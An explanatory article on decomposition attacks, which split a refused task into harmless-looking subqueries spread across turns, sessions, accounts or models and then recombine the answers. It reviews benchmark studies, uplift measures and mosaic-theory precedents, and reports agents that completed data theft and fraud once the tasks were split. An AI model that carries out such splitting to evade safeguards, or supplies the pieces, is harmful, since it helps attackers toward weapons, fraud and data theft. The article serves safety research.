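# Decomposition attacks that spread a harmful task across harmless-looking queries

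## What is a decomposition attack?

A decomposition attack is a way to get a restricted result from an AI model without asking for it. The attacker splits a task that the model would refuse into smaller requests that each look ordinary, called *subqueries*, and combines the answers outside the model. Researchers study the attack mostly in large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because developers try to stop these models from helping with serious harm, such as making weapons or malicious software.

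The same method works in a harmless case. Suppose a firm is about to buy a competitor, and its staff use an AI assistant that can access calendars and booking systems but must not reveal the merger before it is announced. If an employee asks whether a merger is coming, the assistant refuses to answer. But the same employee may ask which outside lawyers have bookings this month, which executives are travelling and where, and which press slots the communications team holds. The assistant answers, as it should, because people need these facts to arrange their work. If the answers include a law practice that handles takeovers, a finance director's repeated trips to the competitor's home town, and a press slot early on a Monday, the employee can reasonably guess that a merger is coming.

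### The safeguards

Developers rely on two main kinds of safeguard. The first is refusal training, in which a developer takes a model that has already learned to produce text and trains the model itself to decline certain requests. The second is a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that sorts text into allowed and blocked. An input classifier checks the request before the main model answers, and an output classifier checks the answer before the user receives it.

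*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives a general definition of filters of this kind. The provider chooses a set *P* of permissible strings of text. The filter leaves a string unchanged if it belongs to *P*, and otherwise replaces it with one that does, such as a statement that the model cannot answer. The definition treats each string separately. A classifier that allows or blocks a request or answer without seeing other requests is a *per-query classifier*, while a *stateful monitor* also uses earlier requests. According to *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), most language model services judge only the current request. This is slightly too broad for the newest systems. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) describes a production-grade classifier that reads each new message together with the conversation before it,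 but points out that even defences of this sort do not look beyond a single conversation.

Every safeguard has a *protected domain*, the set of subjects or requests that it has to block. In the firm's case, this is anything about the merger. A wider domain catches more attackers but also blocks more people with honest reasons to ask. The *false-block rate* is the share of benign requests that the safeguard blocks. If the firm's staff ask the assistant 5,000 legitimate calendar questions a day, even a 1% false-block rate means 50 wrongful refusals a day.

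Requests are hardest to sort when an honest user and an attacker want the same thing. A secretary booking a hotel asks where the finance director will be on Thursday, and the curious employee asks the same question, perhaps in the same words. The secretary's question is a *matched benign request*, which is an ordinary user's request for the same capability that an attacker seeks through a subquery. Knowledge that is useful for both harmless and harmful ends is *dual-use*. Sun and colleagues hold that reading the single request more closely cannot resolve the ambiguity, because the difference lies in what the asker does with the answer.

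### Split, answer, recombine

Brown and colleagues describe three stages of a decomposition attack in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025). The attacker first splits the task into parts that seem benign individually but together reconstruct the original. The attacker then puts each part to the target model directly, with no need for trick wording because each request is acceptable as it stands. Finally, the attacker uses the collected answers to work out the result that the model would have refused to give.

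A person can split the task and recombine the answers by hand, or a second AI model can do both. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which a smaller model under the attacker's control writes a batch of self-contained subqueries and sends them to the target through whatever filters the target has. The smaller model adds the useful part of each reply to its notes and uses them to write the next batch. After a set number of rounds, it answers the original question from the notes. Because each batch can build on earlier replies, the attacker doesn't need to know every good question at the start. For example, an employee who learns the name of a law practice in one round can ask in the next what that practice is known for.

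Glukhov and colleagues had written the underlying idea as a formula in 2023:

*w* = *S*({*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ})

Here *w* is the forbidden result, the *e*'s are permitted pieces, and *S* is the structure that joins them. In the example of the firm, the pieces are the bookings, the trips and the press slot. The structure is the knowledge that a large acquisition tends to involve specialist lawyers, visits and an announcement. The filter can examine each piece as it passes, but the structure may exist only in the attacker's head.

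The formula also shows a weakness of the attack, which is that someone has to supply *S*. A person who doesn't know how mergers proceed would not know which calendars to ask about, although Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker can sometimes get the structure from the model too. Their limiting case is a model that will output any letter of the alphabet. Every forbidden text consists of letters, but these outputs are useless to an attacker, who would already need the text to request the right letters in the right order. Recombination can also fail, because the bookings that point to a merger could instead come from a lawsuit and a conference that happened at the same time.

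A string of permitted answers proves little unless we know what the attacker could have done without them. Sun and colleagues therefore include a task in their test set only if the service refuses it when asked outright, the attacker's own model cannot complete it alone, and the attacker's model can split it into two or more requests that a per-query classifier should allow, none of them sufficient by itself. Two measures recur in the research. The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful tasks that the attacker completes under a study's own criterion. *Misuse uplift* is the attacker's success with the safeguarded model minus the success with a weaker, unsafeguarded model alone. An attack may succeed with almost no uplift if, for example, the employee would have guessed the merger from office gossip anyway.

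### Where the subqueries go

An attacker can spread the subqueries in several ways, and can combine them.

The simplest method is to ask about neighboring subjects that the safeguard does not cover. Questions about travel, legal bookings and press slots are related to the merger but not directly about it. A classifier that the firm trained to detect talk of acquisitions does not flag them, even if one employee asks them all within five minutes.

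The attacker can also ask the questions in separate conversations or from separate accounts. Unless it has a memory feature, a chatbot begins each conversation with no record of the last, while the user remembers everything. Isak and Dressman tested whether this separation itself matters. They took two harmful tasks, one digital and one physical, which an expert had split into parts, and sent the same parts to nine models in three ways: all in a single prompt, one after another in a single conversation, or each in a fresh session. Another model graded the recombined output against a checklist, with half the items as the threshold for success. Across 1,080 runs in total, average success was 18.7% for the single prompt, 26% for the single conversation and 37.4% for the separate sessions. Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failed runs as the parts were separated further, which fits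 the researchers' guess that a model recognises the goal more easily when it sees the whole chain. Separation made no meaningful difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, and the averages are based on only two tasks.

Isak and Dressman kept each attack within one user's account. When an attack uses several accounts, much depends on whether the provider can tell that they belong to the same user. If it can, they are *linkable accounts*; if not, they are *unlinkable accounts*. In the firm, three colleagues might each ask one question and then combine the answers. The log would contain one ordinary question from each of them, exactly as it would if they had never met.

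Finally, the subqueries can go to different models. The employee asks the firm's assistant about travel and a public chatbot about the law practice, and neither operator has the other's records. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), studied a version in which a capable model with good safeguards does the difficult, harmless part of the task, and a weak model that will produce malicious output does the easy, harmful part. At the firm, the assistant would compile a month of bookings into a clean table, and the employee would then ask a small model on their laptop, which has no instructions about mergers, what the table suggests. The small model's answer is plainly a forbidden one, but that model has no safeguard against giving it, and the well-guarded assistant has supplied only a table.

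### How it differs from a jailbreak

A jailbreak gets a model to produce something its rules forbid. Two kinds closely resemble decomposition. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the user starts with harmless conversation and escalates until the model gives an answer it would have refused at the start. For example, the employee chats about famous takeovers, has the assistant draft a press release for an imaginary one, and then asks for the real names. In payload splitting, the user breaks a forbidden question into fragments, scatters them through a single prompt, and has the model join them and answer.

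Both methods end with the assistant stating the secret. The competitor's name appears in the output next to the word "acquire", where an output classifier can detect it. Glukhov and colleagues (2025) therefore argue that output filters could greatly limit such methods. In a decomposition attack, the assistant never states the secret. Sun and colleagues write that no individual answer needs to be prohibited, because the harm appears only when the answers are combined.

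A decomposition attack differs from a jailbreak in that the protected model itself never has to say the forbidden thing. The number of messages doesn't determine which kind of attack it is. A jailbreak can be a single message, and three calendar questions in one conversation are still a decomposition attack if the employee draws the conclusion alone.

The distinction affects how to test a model. The usual jailbreak test scores each answer as forbidden or not, and a model could pass it while supplying every piece an attacker needs. Glukhov and colleagues therefore measure how much closer the exchange brings the attacker to the right answer.

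### Older versions of the problem

People combined permitted answers to learn protected information long before language models existed. Suppose a payroll database reports total pay only for groups of five or more people. A user asks for the total for a department of twelve, which is $600,000, and then for the eleven who joined before this year, which is $545,000. Both queries are allowed, and the $55,000 difference is the newcomer's salary. Researchers who study statistical databases call this an inference attack. Glukhov and colleagues draw a parallel with privacy research, where data holders first tried to protect people by deleting names and other identifiers. That failed because outsiders could combine the remaining data with other information. Differential privacy, a framework Cynthia Dwork introduced in 2006, adds a controlled amount of noise to the data or the answers so that no single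 person's record can change the outcome much.

In American secrecy law, this problem is known as the mosaic. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), heard by the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, 27 individuals and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War wanted to know whether the National Security Agency had acquired their international messages. The judges reasoned that a foreign government in touch with several of the plaintiffs could compare whose messages the agency had and had not acquired, and so learn which circuits it was monitoring, even though a yes or no about one person seems to reveal little. They compared intelligence work to building a mosaic from "seemingly innocuous information" and allowed the agency not to answer.

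Officials never agreed on whether a compilation can deserve protection when none of its items does. In *Classification of Compilations of Information*, Quist (1991), a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear complex, defended what he called the keystone principle, which holds that if a compilation is secret, at least one of its items must be secret too. Otherwise, an adversary could gather the open items and compile them. *Executive Order 13526* (2009), published by the Information Security Oversight Office, takes the opposite view for cases where the compilation reveals an association that the items do not.

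Quist recounts a court case that closely resembles this problem. A reporter asked the US Army for its readiness ratings of all 168 major combat units. An Army regulation described the rating of a single unit as unclassified, but the Army refused to release the set. The district court ordered the release, partly because different people could request the ratings one at a time. The Army replied that it would have noticed such an attempt very early. An appeals court sided with the Army in 1982, and by then the Army had rewritten its regulation to make the single ratings confidential.

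Both of the Army's remedies have counterparts for AI models. Making a single piece secret corresponds to widening the protected domain, which causes more false blocks. Watching for piecemeal requests corresponds to running a stateful monitor. But a model provider is in a weaker position than the Army, which held the full table and could lock it away. In a decomposition attack, the attacker compiles the pieces, and the provider may never see the result. Jaffer (2010) observes in *The Mosaic Theory* that the mosaic theory is uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but people usually offer it as an argument for withholding information. Its legal history is also a warning, because if any harmless item might complete some picture, the theory can justify withholding nearly anything.

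Glukhov and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2023 under the name "Mosaic Prompts". They cited an earlier fictional example from Isaac Asimov, in which several robots together poison a man, each carrying out a step that looks innocent to it. They argued, mainly on theoretical grounds, that filtering is futile in most cases because a filter that checks single strings cannot detect the larger whole they belong to. They urged providers to borrow access controls and user monitoring from computer security. In their 2025 paper, they called the automated version a decomposition attack and tested it against models with working filters.

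## How much do the recombined answers help an attacker?

An attacker can get an answer to every subquery and still gain little. In January 2025 a man blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel after asking ChatGPT several fairly ordinary-looking questions, none of them a request for bomb-making instructions. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) use the case as an example of a split task, but a search engine might have helped him just as much.

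Misuse uplift, which measures what the safeguarded model adds, has a simple formula:

*U* = *r*(attack) − *r*(weak)

Here *r*(attack) is the share of a set of harmful tasks that the attacker completes with the safeguarded model's help, and *r*(weak) is the share that a weaker model without safeguards completes when asked directly. If the weak model completes 25 tasks out of 100 and the attack completes 60, the uplift is 35 percentage points.

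The formula is informative only if the test set consists of tasks that weak models fail, that safeguarded models refuse, and that a strong model could complete without safeguards. If the weak model already completes 90 out of 100 tasks, uplift cannot exceed 10 points. If the safeguarded model answers when asked outright, the attacker has no reason to split the task. If no model could do the task even without safeguards, both rates are zero.

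Older test sets fail to meet at least one of these conditions. WMDP is a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of its questions without refusing. Brown and colleagues therefore object to the 2025 experiments by Glukhov and colleagues, which used WMDP questions. HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, is too easy. With a simple jailbreak, most models scored above 80% on its chemical, biological and cybercrime requests, including weak models that anyone can download.

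### Fifty questions that models refuse

Brown and colleagues built their own set, called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to be more dangerous, then removed most of the results in three steps. They kept a question only if three strong and compliant models (DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1) chose the same answer, which left 4,042 of 4,800 candidates. They then kept those that Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet refused, which left 1,227. Finally, they kept those that two weaker open models got wrong in at least four runs out of five. Fifty biology questions survived, and a similar process gave 15 on cybersecurity. (The paper's appendix describes three rounds of generation that add up to 7,500 biology candidates, not 4,800. Either way, about 1% survived.)

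Brown and colleagues use the answers that the three strong models agreed on as the answer key, treating agreement as a proxy for correctness. There is some evidence that the questions measure real ability. Across ten models, scores on the new set had a rank correlation of 0.94 with general ability on biology tests, compared with 0.11 for scores on the biology part of WMDP.

In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, split each biology question into subqueries, sent them to a stronger target model and worked out an answer from the replies. In a second version of this attack, Brown and colleagues first trained the small model to split questions better, using 700 examples based on harmless exam questions. They also ran four jailbreaks, and allowed every attack 12 calls to the target per question. The table gives the percentage of questions that each method answered correctly.

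| Target model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Decomposition | Decomposition, trained splitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 45.3 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 52.8 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 82.0 | 81.2 |

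The clearest case is GPT-5, which refused nearly every question outright and held up well against jailbreaks, but decomposition brought the score to between 45% and 51%. This is probably because GPT-5 answered 48.3% of the subqueries and only about 1% of the original questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42.0% of the subqueries and 3% of the original questions.

Among the other models, decomposition without the trained splitter beat the best jailbreak only on GPT-5. With the trained splitter, it also beat the best jailbreak on o3 and GPT-4o, and roughly matched it on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On o3-mini, which rarely refused, all four jailbreaks did better than either version of decomposition. The attack seems to matter most on models whose developers have already made jailbreaks hard.

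When GPT-4.1 was willing to answer a question anyway, as with the ordinary WMDP questions, splitting it gave lower accuracy than asking directly. This drop is not surprising, since the target sees each part without the context of the others and a much weaker model has to combine the replies. The drop also rules out the possibility that splitting helped on refused questions simply because several calls to a model beat one call on any task.

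### What counts as the attacker's gain

GPT-5's misuse uplift is roughly 15 to 20 points over a baseline of about 30%, a real gain but much smaller than the table's rise from 1.3% to around 50% suggests. The 1.3% is too low a baseline because a model that refuses scores below someone who guesses, and guessing among four options gets 25%. The 30% baseline comes from Qwen2.5-7B, which Brown and colleagues report did about as well as chance on its own and scored between 28% and 33% when it split the questions, answered its own subqueries and recombined the replies.

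The multiple-choice format probably also makes the attack look more effective than it would be in practice. The attacker starts with a short list that contains the right answer and can ask about each option in turn. Someone planning real harm has no such list and has to produce a method rather than recognise one.

Fifty questions is also a small sample. At an accuracy near 50%, the choice of questions alone gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which repeated runs on the same questions cannot reduce. That error could explain the differences of a few points between methods on other models, but the 27-point lead over the best jailbreak on GPT-5 is too large to dismiss this way. The 15 cybersecurity questions are even weaker evidence. They also showed uplift, but less of it, partly because models refused fewer of those questions to begin with.

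The attacker's gain depends most on the weak model. Brown and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger open models in place of Qwen2.5-7B, using six subqueries per question and no trained splitter. Qwen2.5-72B answered 68% of the questions alone and 78% with GPT-5's help, while Qwen3-235B answered 73% with or without help. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the target, the two models gained 20 and 12 points respectively. Llama 3.1 405B seemed to benefit much more, by 37 points with GPT-5, but only because it refused many questions and so started from 34%. An attacker can remove those refusals from an open model with modest extra training, which would eliminate much of the apparent gain.

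Uplift therefore depends on both the safeguarded model and the open one, and it shrinks as open models catch up. Brown and colleagues point out that some uplift could remain even if the two became equally capable. A provider may run the same model a hundred times faster than an attacker's own computer can, or connect it to tools and private data that the attacker lacks. Both advantages are plausible, but their experiments don't measure either one.

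### Separate sessions and tool-using agents

Brown and colleagues compared splitting with other attacks, but did not test how much success depends on whether the parts arrive together. Isak and Dressman tested this and found that average success was twice as high when the parts were sent in separate sessions as when they were sent in a single prompt. The 95% confidence intervals for their three ways of sending the parts do not overlap, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the difference. It is less clear what the averages represent, because individual results varied widely. The two tasks were phishing and an improvised incendiary weapon. GPT-5.6 Sol earned no points on the weapon checklist however the parts were sent, while GPT-5-mini produced the main component of the phishing task in 82% of its runs.

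These figures are attack success rates. They do not measure uplift, because Isak and Dressman did not test what a weak model could do alone. Two of the eight items on their phishing checklist give credit for the absence of a flaw, and GPT-5.6 Sol earned both in 21.7% of runs without producing the thing that was supposed to be free of the flaw. Since a run counted as a success at half the points, these points could have turned some failures into successes. Isak and Dressman acknowledge that the threshold is a convention and that other settings would change the absolute numbers.

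*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) presents a much larger test that involves actions rather than answers. Its test set, DecompBench, is for agents, language models that can use tools to carry out work. The agent works inside a simulated company with a code repository, a database, file storage and a chat system. The tasks include stealing data, altering audit records and financial fraud.

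Kothamasu and colleagues designed the tasks to be divisible. They wrote 101 templates by hand, each a diagram of steps in which later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. Software filled in the steps from a catalogue of 335 individually neutral operations, such as querying a table or posting a message. GPT-4o then turned each diagram into a plain description of the harmful goal, and the researchers checked the results. This process produced 253 tasks. For the attack, GPT-4o received only the goal and information about the company's systems, and split each task into three to nine subqueries, six on average.

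The individual subqueries rarely appeared harmful. Three safety classifiers that had played no role in building the set labelled about 97% of the 1,522 subqueries benign when given them one at a time. A human reviewer checked a sample of 150 and agreed with the classifiers' labels in 95% to 99% of cases.

Each agent attempted every task twice, once as a single request and once as a series of subqueries with the conversation cleared after each. Files and database changes stayed in place between subqueries. To succeed, an agent had to meet every condition for the task. Fixed rules checked about three-quarters of the conditions, so this test depends less on an AI judge than most others do. The table gives percentages of the 253 tasks. In the split attempts, a refusal means that the agent declined at least one subquery.

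| Agent | Refused, whole task | Refused, split task | Success, whole task | Success, split task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3 | 5.7 | 0 | 68.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 6.2 | 0 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5 | 92.9 | 9.1 | 0 | 64.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7 | 16.6 | 0 | 48.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 14.6 | 0 | 42.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8 | 1.8 | 15.7 | 32.0 |

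The results matter partly because the models are recent. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out in 2026, whereas every target in Brown and colleagues' study dates from 2025 or earlier. Splitting the tasks still raised both models' success rates from zero to more than 40%, though each model's result comes from a single run. Both succeeded less often than smaller and older models in the same families. Kothamasu and colleagues read the agents' logs and attribute this to overthinking, although these two models also refused split tasks more often than the others.

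Most of the split tasks that failed did so because the agent made a mistake, such as sending a malformed command to the database, rather than because it refused. Mistakes caused between 68% and 97% of these failures, depending on the agent. An agent that made fewer mistakes would probably complete more of these tasks, unless it also became better at refusing.

DecompBench includes a weak model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed, which refused nothing but completed none of the tasks. Measured against it, the uplift is 42.7 points from Claude Opus 5 and 68.3 from GPT-5-mini. But an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 is a low baseline, and the attacker has better options. GLM-5.3, an open model that anyone with enough hardware can run privately, completed 53% of the tasks once GPT-4o had split them, more than either Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who can run GLM-5.3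 gains nothing on this test by sending the same subqueries to those two services, although GPT-5-mini would still add about 15 points.

The effect may also look larger than it would for harmful tasks in general because the tasks were designed for splitting. Kothamasu and colleagues ran three of their agents on MT-AgentRisk, a set of 365 tasks that other researchers had adapted from existing tests. Splitting raised success on those tasks from about 30% to between 45% and 51%. The gain was smaller partly because the agents refused fewer of those tasks when asked outright, so there were fewer refusals for splitting to get around.

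### Does a better model make the attack stronger?

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, give a mathematical account of how the attack could improve with the model that answers the subqueries. Imagine an ideal source that answers every permitted question exactly as the training data would. Let *R\** be the probability that *k* answers from this source, once combined, produce a forbidden result. Let *R* be the same probability when the answers come from the actual model. The excess loss, Δ, measures how far the model's answers depart from the ideal source's on average, and is zero for a perfect copy. The result is:

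|*R* − *R\**| ≤ √(*k*Δ/2)

In the proof, the attacker asks each subquery in a fresh session, so the answers are independent and their departures from the ideal add up to *k*Δ. Combining the answers cannot increase this total, because putting two sets of data through the same process never makes them easier to tell apart. Pinsker's inequality then implies that the probability of any event, including a forbidden result, differs by at most √(*k*Δ/2) between the two sources.

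The theorem holds for any forbidden result, and it implies that a model's risk approaches *R\** as its excess loss shrinks to zero. The value of *R\** depends on the training data. If the ingredients of the result are scattered through that data, *R\** may be high, and a model that copies the data closely must carry nearly the same risk, even if the forbidden text never appeared there as a whole. If the ingredients are missing, *R\** is close to zero, and a close copy must carry little risk too. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that larger models are more dangerous.

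The bound is informative only when Δ is small. With five subqueries and Δ = 0.01, it is about 0.16, so if *R\** were 0.40, the model's risk would lie between 0.24 and 0.56. With Δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.5 and the risk could be anything from zero to 0.90. At Δ = 0.4, the bound reaches 1 and excludes nothing. Δ covers a whole answer, so an excess of just 0.01 for each token (a word or piece of a word) adds up to 1 over 100 tokens. For answers of useful length, the bound is probably too loose to give a meaningful estimate. Refusal training loosens the bound further if it moves a model's answers away from what the training data would suggest.

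The theorem is better read as a description of a mechanism, and Liao and colleagues looked for that mechanism in two experiments. In the smaller one, they broke 100 sets of WikiHow instructions into separate facts and added the facts, but not the instructions, to a body of training text. They then trained small models of five different widths on that text. The wider models assigned a higher probability to the missing instructions, which suggests that they were better at combining facts they had been trained on separately. However, the models had only three layers, and the experiment measured the probability they assigned to the instructions, not whether they could write them.

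The larger experiment tested existing chat models on 600 harmful goals, 50 in each of 12 subjects. A Qwen2.5 model with its refusals removed split each goal into five neutrally worded subqueries and later combined the answers. Only the model that answered the subqueries changed. Four AI judges compared the combined results from two models for the same goal and chose the one that would help an attacker more. A verdict counted if at least three judges agreed. Within the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, larger models tended to beat smaller ones.

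Model size did not fully explain the results. DeepSeek-Chat did relatively poorly, and it also refused outright more often than any other model, on 11.1% of subqueries. GPT-5.2 refused outright on only 1.8%, but gave partial refusals on another 19.2%, declining the request while still supplying something useful. Even so, its combined answers did well in the comparisons.

Liao and colleagues call partial refusals the critical failure mode, since the attacker can collect the useful part and ignore the refusal. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it sounds. Their grading rules define partial refusals as containing some useful information, so the 19.2% figure measures how common such replies are, not how much they help. GPT-5.2 also answered 79% of the subqueries without any refusal, and those answers alone could explain its strong results. A more direct test would combine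 only the partial refusals and measure how much they help the attacker.

The judging is weaker still. When comparing GPT-5.2 with Qwen3-32B, all four judges agreed on just 20.5% of goals. Their agreement was 0.066 on a standard measure where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Liao and colleagues also had AI judges score each combined answer separately from 0 to 1. Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, averaged 0.85, while GPT-5.2 averaged 0.98. The tiny model may be nearly as useful to an attacker as a leading one, the judges may have rewarded answers that merely looked specific and convincing, or the model that combined the answers may have added its own knowledge, against its instructions. Liao and colleagues did not compare the results with direct requests, so their scores rank models against one another but don't measure uplift.

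Other work on AI judges gives further reason for caution. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, studied safeguards for biology assistants and found that what information remains in the answer a user receives cannot be determined from refusal rates. Mahato also set standards in advance for AI models that would check this remaining content, but no model that scored several criteria together met them.

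### Who can split the task?

A person who can divide a dangerous task into the right questions may already know most of what the answers would provide. This objection is strongest against Isak and Dressman's results, because an expert divided their tasks into questions. An attacker without that expertise might not achieve the same success rate.

This objection is weaker against Brown and colleagues, whose splitter was a small model that couldn't answer the questions. Training it on harmless examples made its subqueries more productive without giving it the missing knowledge. When the same trained splitter had only Qwen2.5-7B to answer its subqueries, accuracy barely changed. So splitting a task well is at least partly separate from knowing the subject, and a novice can use a model to do it. This reply is somewhat weakened by the multiple-choice options, which included technical terms that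 a novice might not know to ask about. DecompBench doesn't have that problem, but GPT-4o received details of the company's systems that a real outsider would first have to discover.

Small models are an imperfect substitute for people. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports a trial in which novices worked on biosecurity-related problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest ones. Those with access to language models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

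The trial tested access to language models, not decomposition, so it cannot show how much splitting adds. If models rarely refuse people's questions, people have little need to split them. The trial also found that the models working alone often scored higher than the novices who were using them, so a human attacker may get less out of the answers than the pipelines in the automated studies do.

A human trial of splitting would need to give all participants a capable open model and let only some of them also send permitted questions to a safeguarded one. It could recruit participants as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) did. That study accepted only people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory methods, gave them all four hours of general training in using language models, then randomly assigned them to groups. With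 harmless tasks of similar difficulty, the difference in performance between the two groups would be the human equivalent of misuse uplift.

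## What changes when the subqueries go to different models?

An attacker who uses only one safeguarded model has to keep every subquery harmless. If the attacker also has a model that refuses nothing, some subqueries can be openly malicious, as long as they are easy enough for that model. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt tested this approach with a strong, safeguarded model and a weak, unsafeguarded one.

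In Jones and colleagues' formal version, the attacker has a set of models. At each turn, the attacker reviews all the models' outputs so far, chooses a model and writes a prompt for it. The attack succeeds if an output meets the harmful goal within a fixed number of turns. If the set contains only copies of one model, this is single-model misuse. Adding models helps when their strengths differ, but not if the attacker could produce the malicious output unaided. Jones and colleagues therefore mostly consider attackers who want to automate the work and must fix one strategy in advance.

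### Results on four tasks

The experiments date from 2024, and newer models have since replaced all those they used. The strong models were three versions of Claude 3 and the image generator DALL-E 3. The weak ones were open models such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B.

For two of the tasks, a person chose how to split the work between the models. The coding task was to produce a working program with a deliberate security flaw. The strong model wrote a secure program, and the weak model edited the flaw into it. The test set had 100 programming exercises with three possible flaws each. The image task was to produce a realistic picture of a nude person in a described scene. DALL-E 3 drew the scene with the person clothed, and Stable Diffusion, an older open model, altered it.

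The other two tasks were writing hacking scripts, with 130 examples, and writing tweets that would lower a user's opinion of a politician. These were harder to split by hand, so the weak model did the planning. It wrote three harmless tasks that were related to the malicious one but didn't have to be parts of it. The strong model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as worked examples when it attempted the original task. For the tweets, GPT-4 used old tweet histories to simulate the users' reactions.

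The table gives success rates as percentages. In the column "Weak alone, split", the weak model did every step of the split task. The strong model is DALL-E 3 for images and Claude 3 Opus for everything else.

| Task | Weak model | Strong alone | Weak alone | Weak alone, split | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed code | Llama 2 70B | 0 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 42.7 |
| Flawed code | Mistral 7B | 0 | 24.3 | 17.0 | 49.7 |
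| Flawed code | Mixtral 8x7B | 0 | 25.3 | 16.3 | 31.3 |
| Images, everyday activities | Stable Diffusion | 0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 14.0 |
| Images, unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 30.0 |
| Images, yoga on a beach | Stable Diffusion | 1.0 | 0 | 12.0 | 54.0 |
| Hacking scripts | Mistral 7B | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B | 1.5 | 10.8 | 8.5 | 21.5 |
| Tweets, one user | Mistral 7B | 0 | 47.3 | 68.0 | 71.7 |
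| Tweets, two users at once | Mistral 7B | 0 | 17.7 | 25.3 | 33.7 |

Comparing the last two columns separates the strong model's contribution from the effect of splitting. On code and scripts, splitting without a strong model brought no real gain and often lowered success, so the improvement came from Opus. But on tweets for one user, splitting alone raised Mistral 7B from 47.3% to 68.0%, and Opus added only 3.7 points, about one standard error. Mixtral's six-point gain on code could also be chance, and Mixtral did slightly worse with Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller model than Opus, than it did alone.

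Jones and colleagues conclude that the danger grows as either model improves, but their evidence is uneven. On code, Llama 2 13B paired with Opus did worse than the smaller 7B version paired with Opus. Replacing Haiku with Opus raised Llama 2 70B's success only from 39.0% to 42.7%, so most of the benefit came from having any of the Claude models write the program. An attacker may not need the best model for the harmless step, and may be able to choose among several providers.

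The researchers used GPT-4 to judge whether the code and scripts worked, and some of them admit they struggled to check the code without a language model's help. But the researchers labelled the images themselves, in shuffled order and without knowing which method produced each one. They found the same pattern, so a biased AI judge can't explain all the results. They made only weak attempts to jailbreak the strong models, so a good jailbreak might have beaten the combinations on some tasks.

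### What a test of one model leaves out

The final version of the study, published in 2025, defines a safe model as one that fails to accomplish the malicious task by itself, because developers usually test models this way. Claude 3 Opus met this definition on the coding task, where it scored zero alone. The test did not cover combinations of models, and Opus and Llama 2 together succeeded 42.7% of the time, with Opus supplying the program.

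Jones and colleagues reject defining a safe model as one that always refuses to produce malicious output, because they consider this both too strict and too lax. A spell-checker would be unsafe under this definition because it corrects harmful text without objecting. A powerful new model that refused malicious requests would count as safe, however much it helped a weaker model produce malicious output. They propose treating safety as a property of the whole ecosystem of models.

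A safety verdict can also go out of date without any change to the model, because each later release creates new combinations of models that the developer couldn't have tested. Jones and colleagues therefore want developers to keep testing a model for as long as it is in use. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) extends the problem to training, where an attacker uses a safeguarded model's answers to strengthen an open model and then no longer needs the safeguarded one.

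The provider's records have the same gap, because the company that runs the strong model sees only harmless requests. The malicious ones go to a model on the attacker's own computer, where nobody else keeps a log. If the attacker divides the harmless requests between two companies, each sees only some of them. Even a stateful monitor that reads everything a customer has ever sent to one company would have an incomplete history.

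Jones and colleagues suggest looking for the finished product instead. GitHub, where programmers publish code, could use a strong model to find and remove deliberately flawed programs. This would be expensive, require many platforms to take part, and miss anything the attacker never uploads, such as a script they run themselves.

### As open models improve

Open models are also called *open-weight models* because their developers publish the parameters. A better open model can write better subqueries and make better use of the answers, but it can also do more of the task on its own. The attacker's success rises both with and without the safeguarded model, so misuse uplift can rise or fall.

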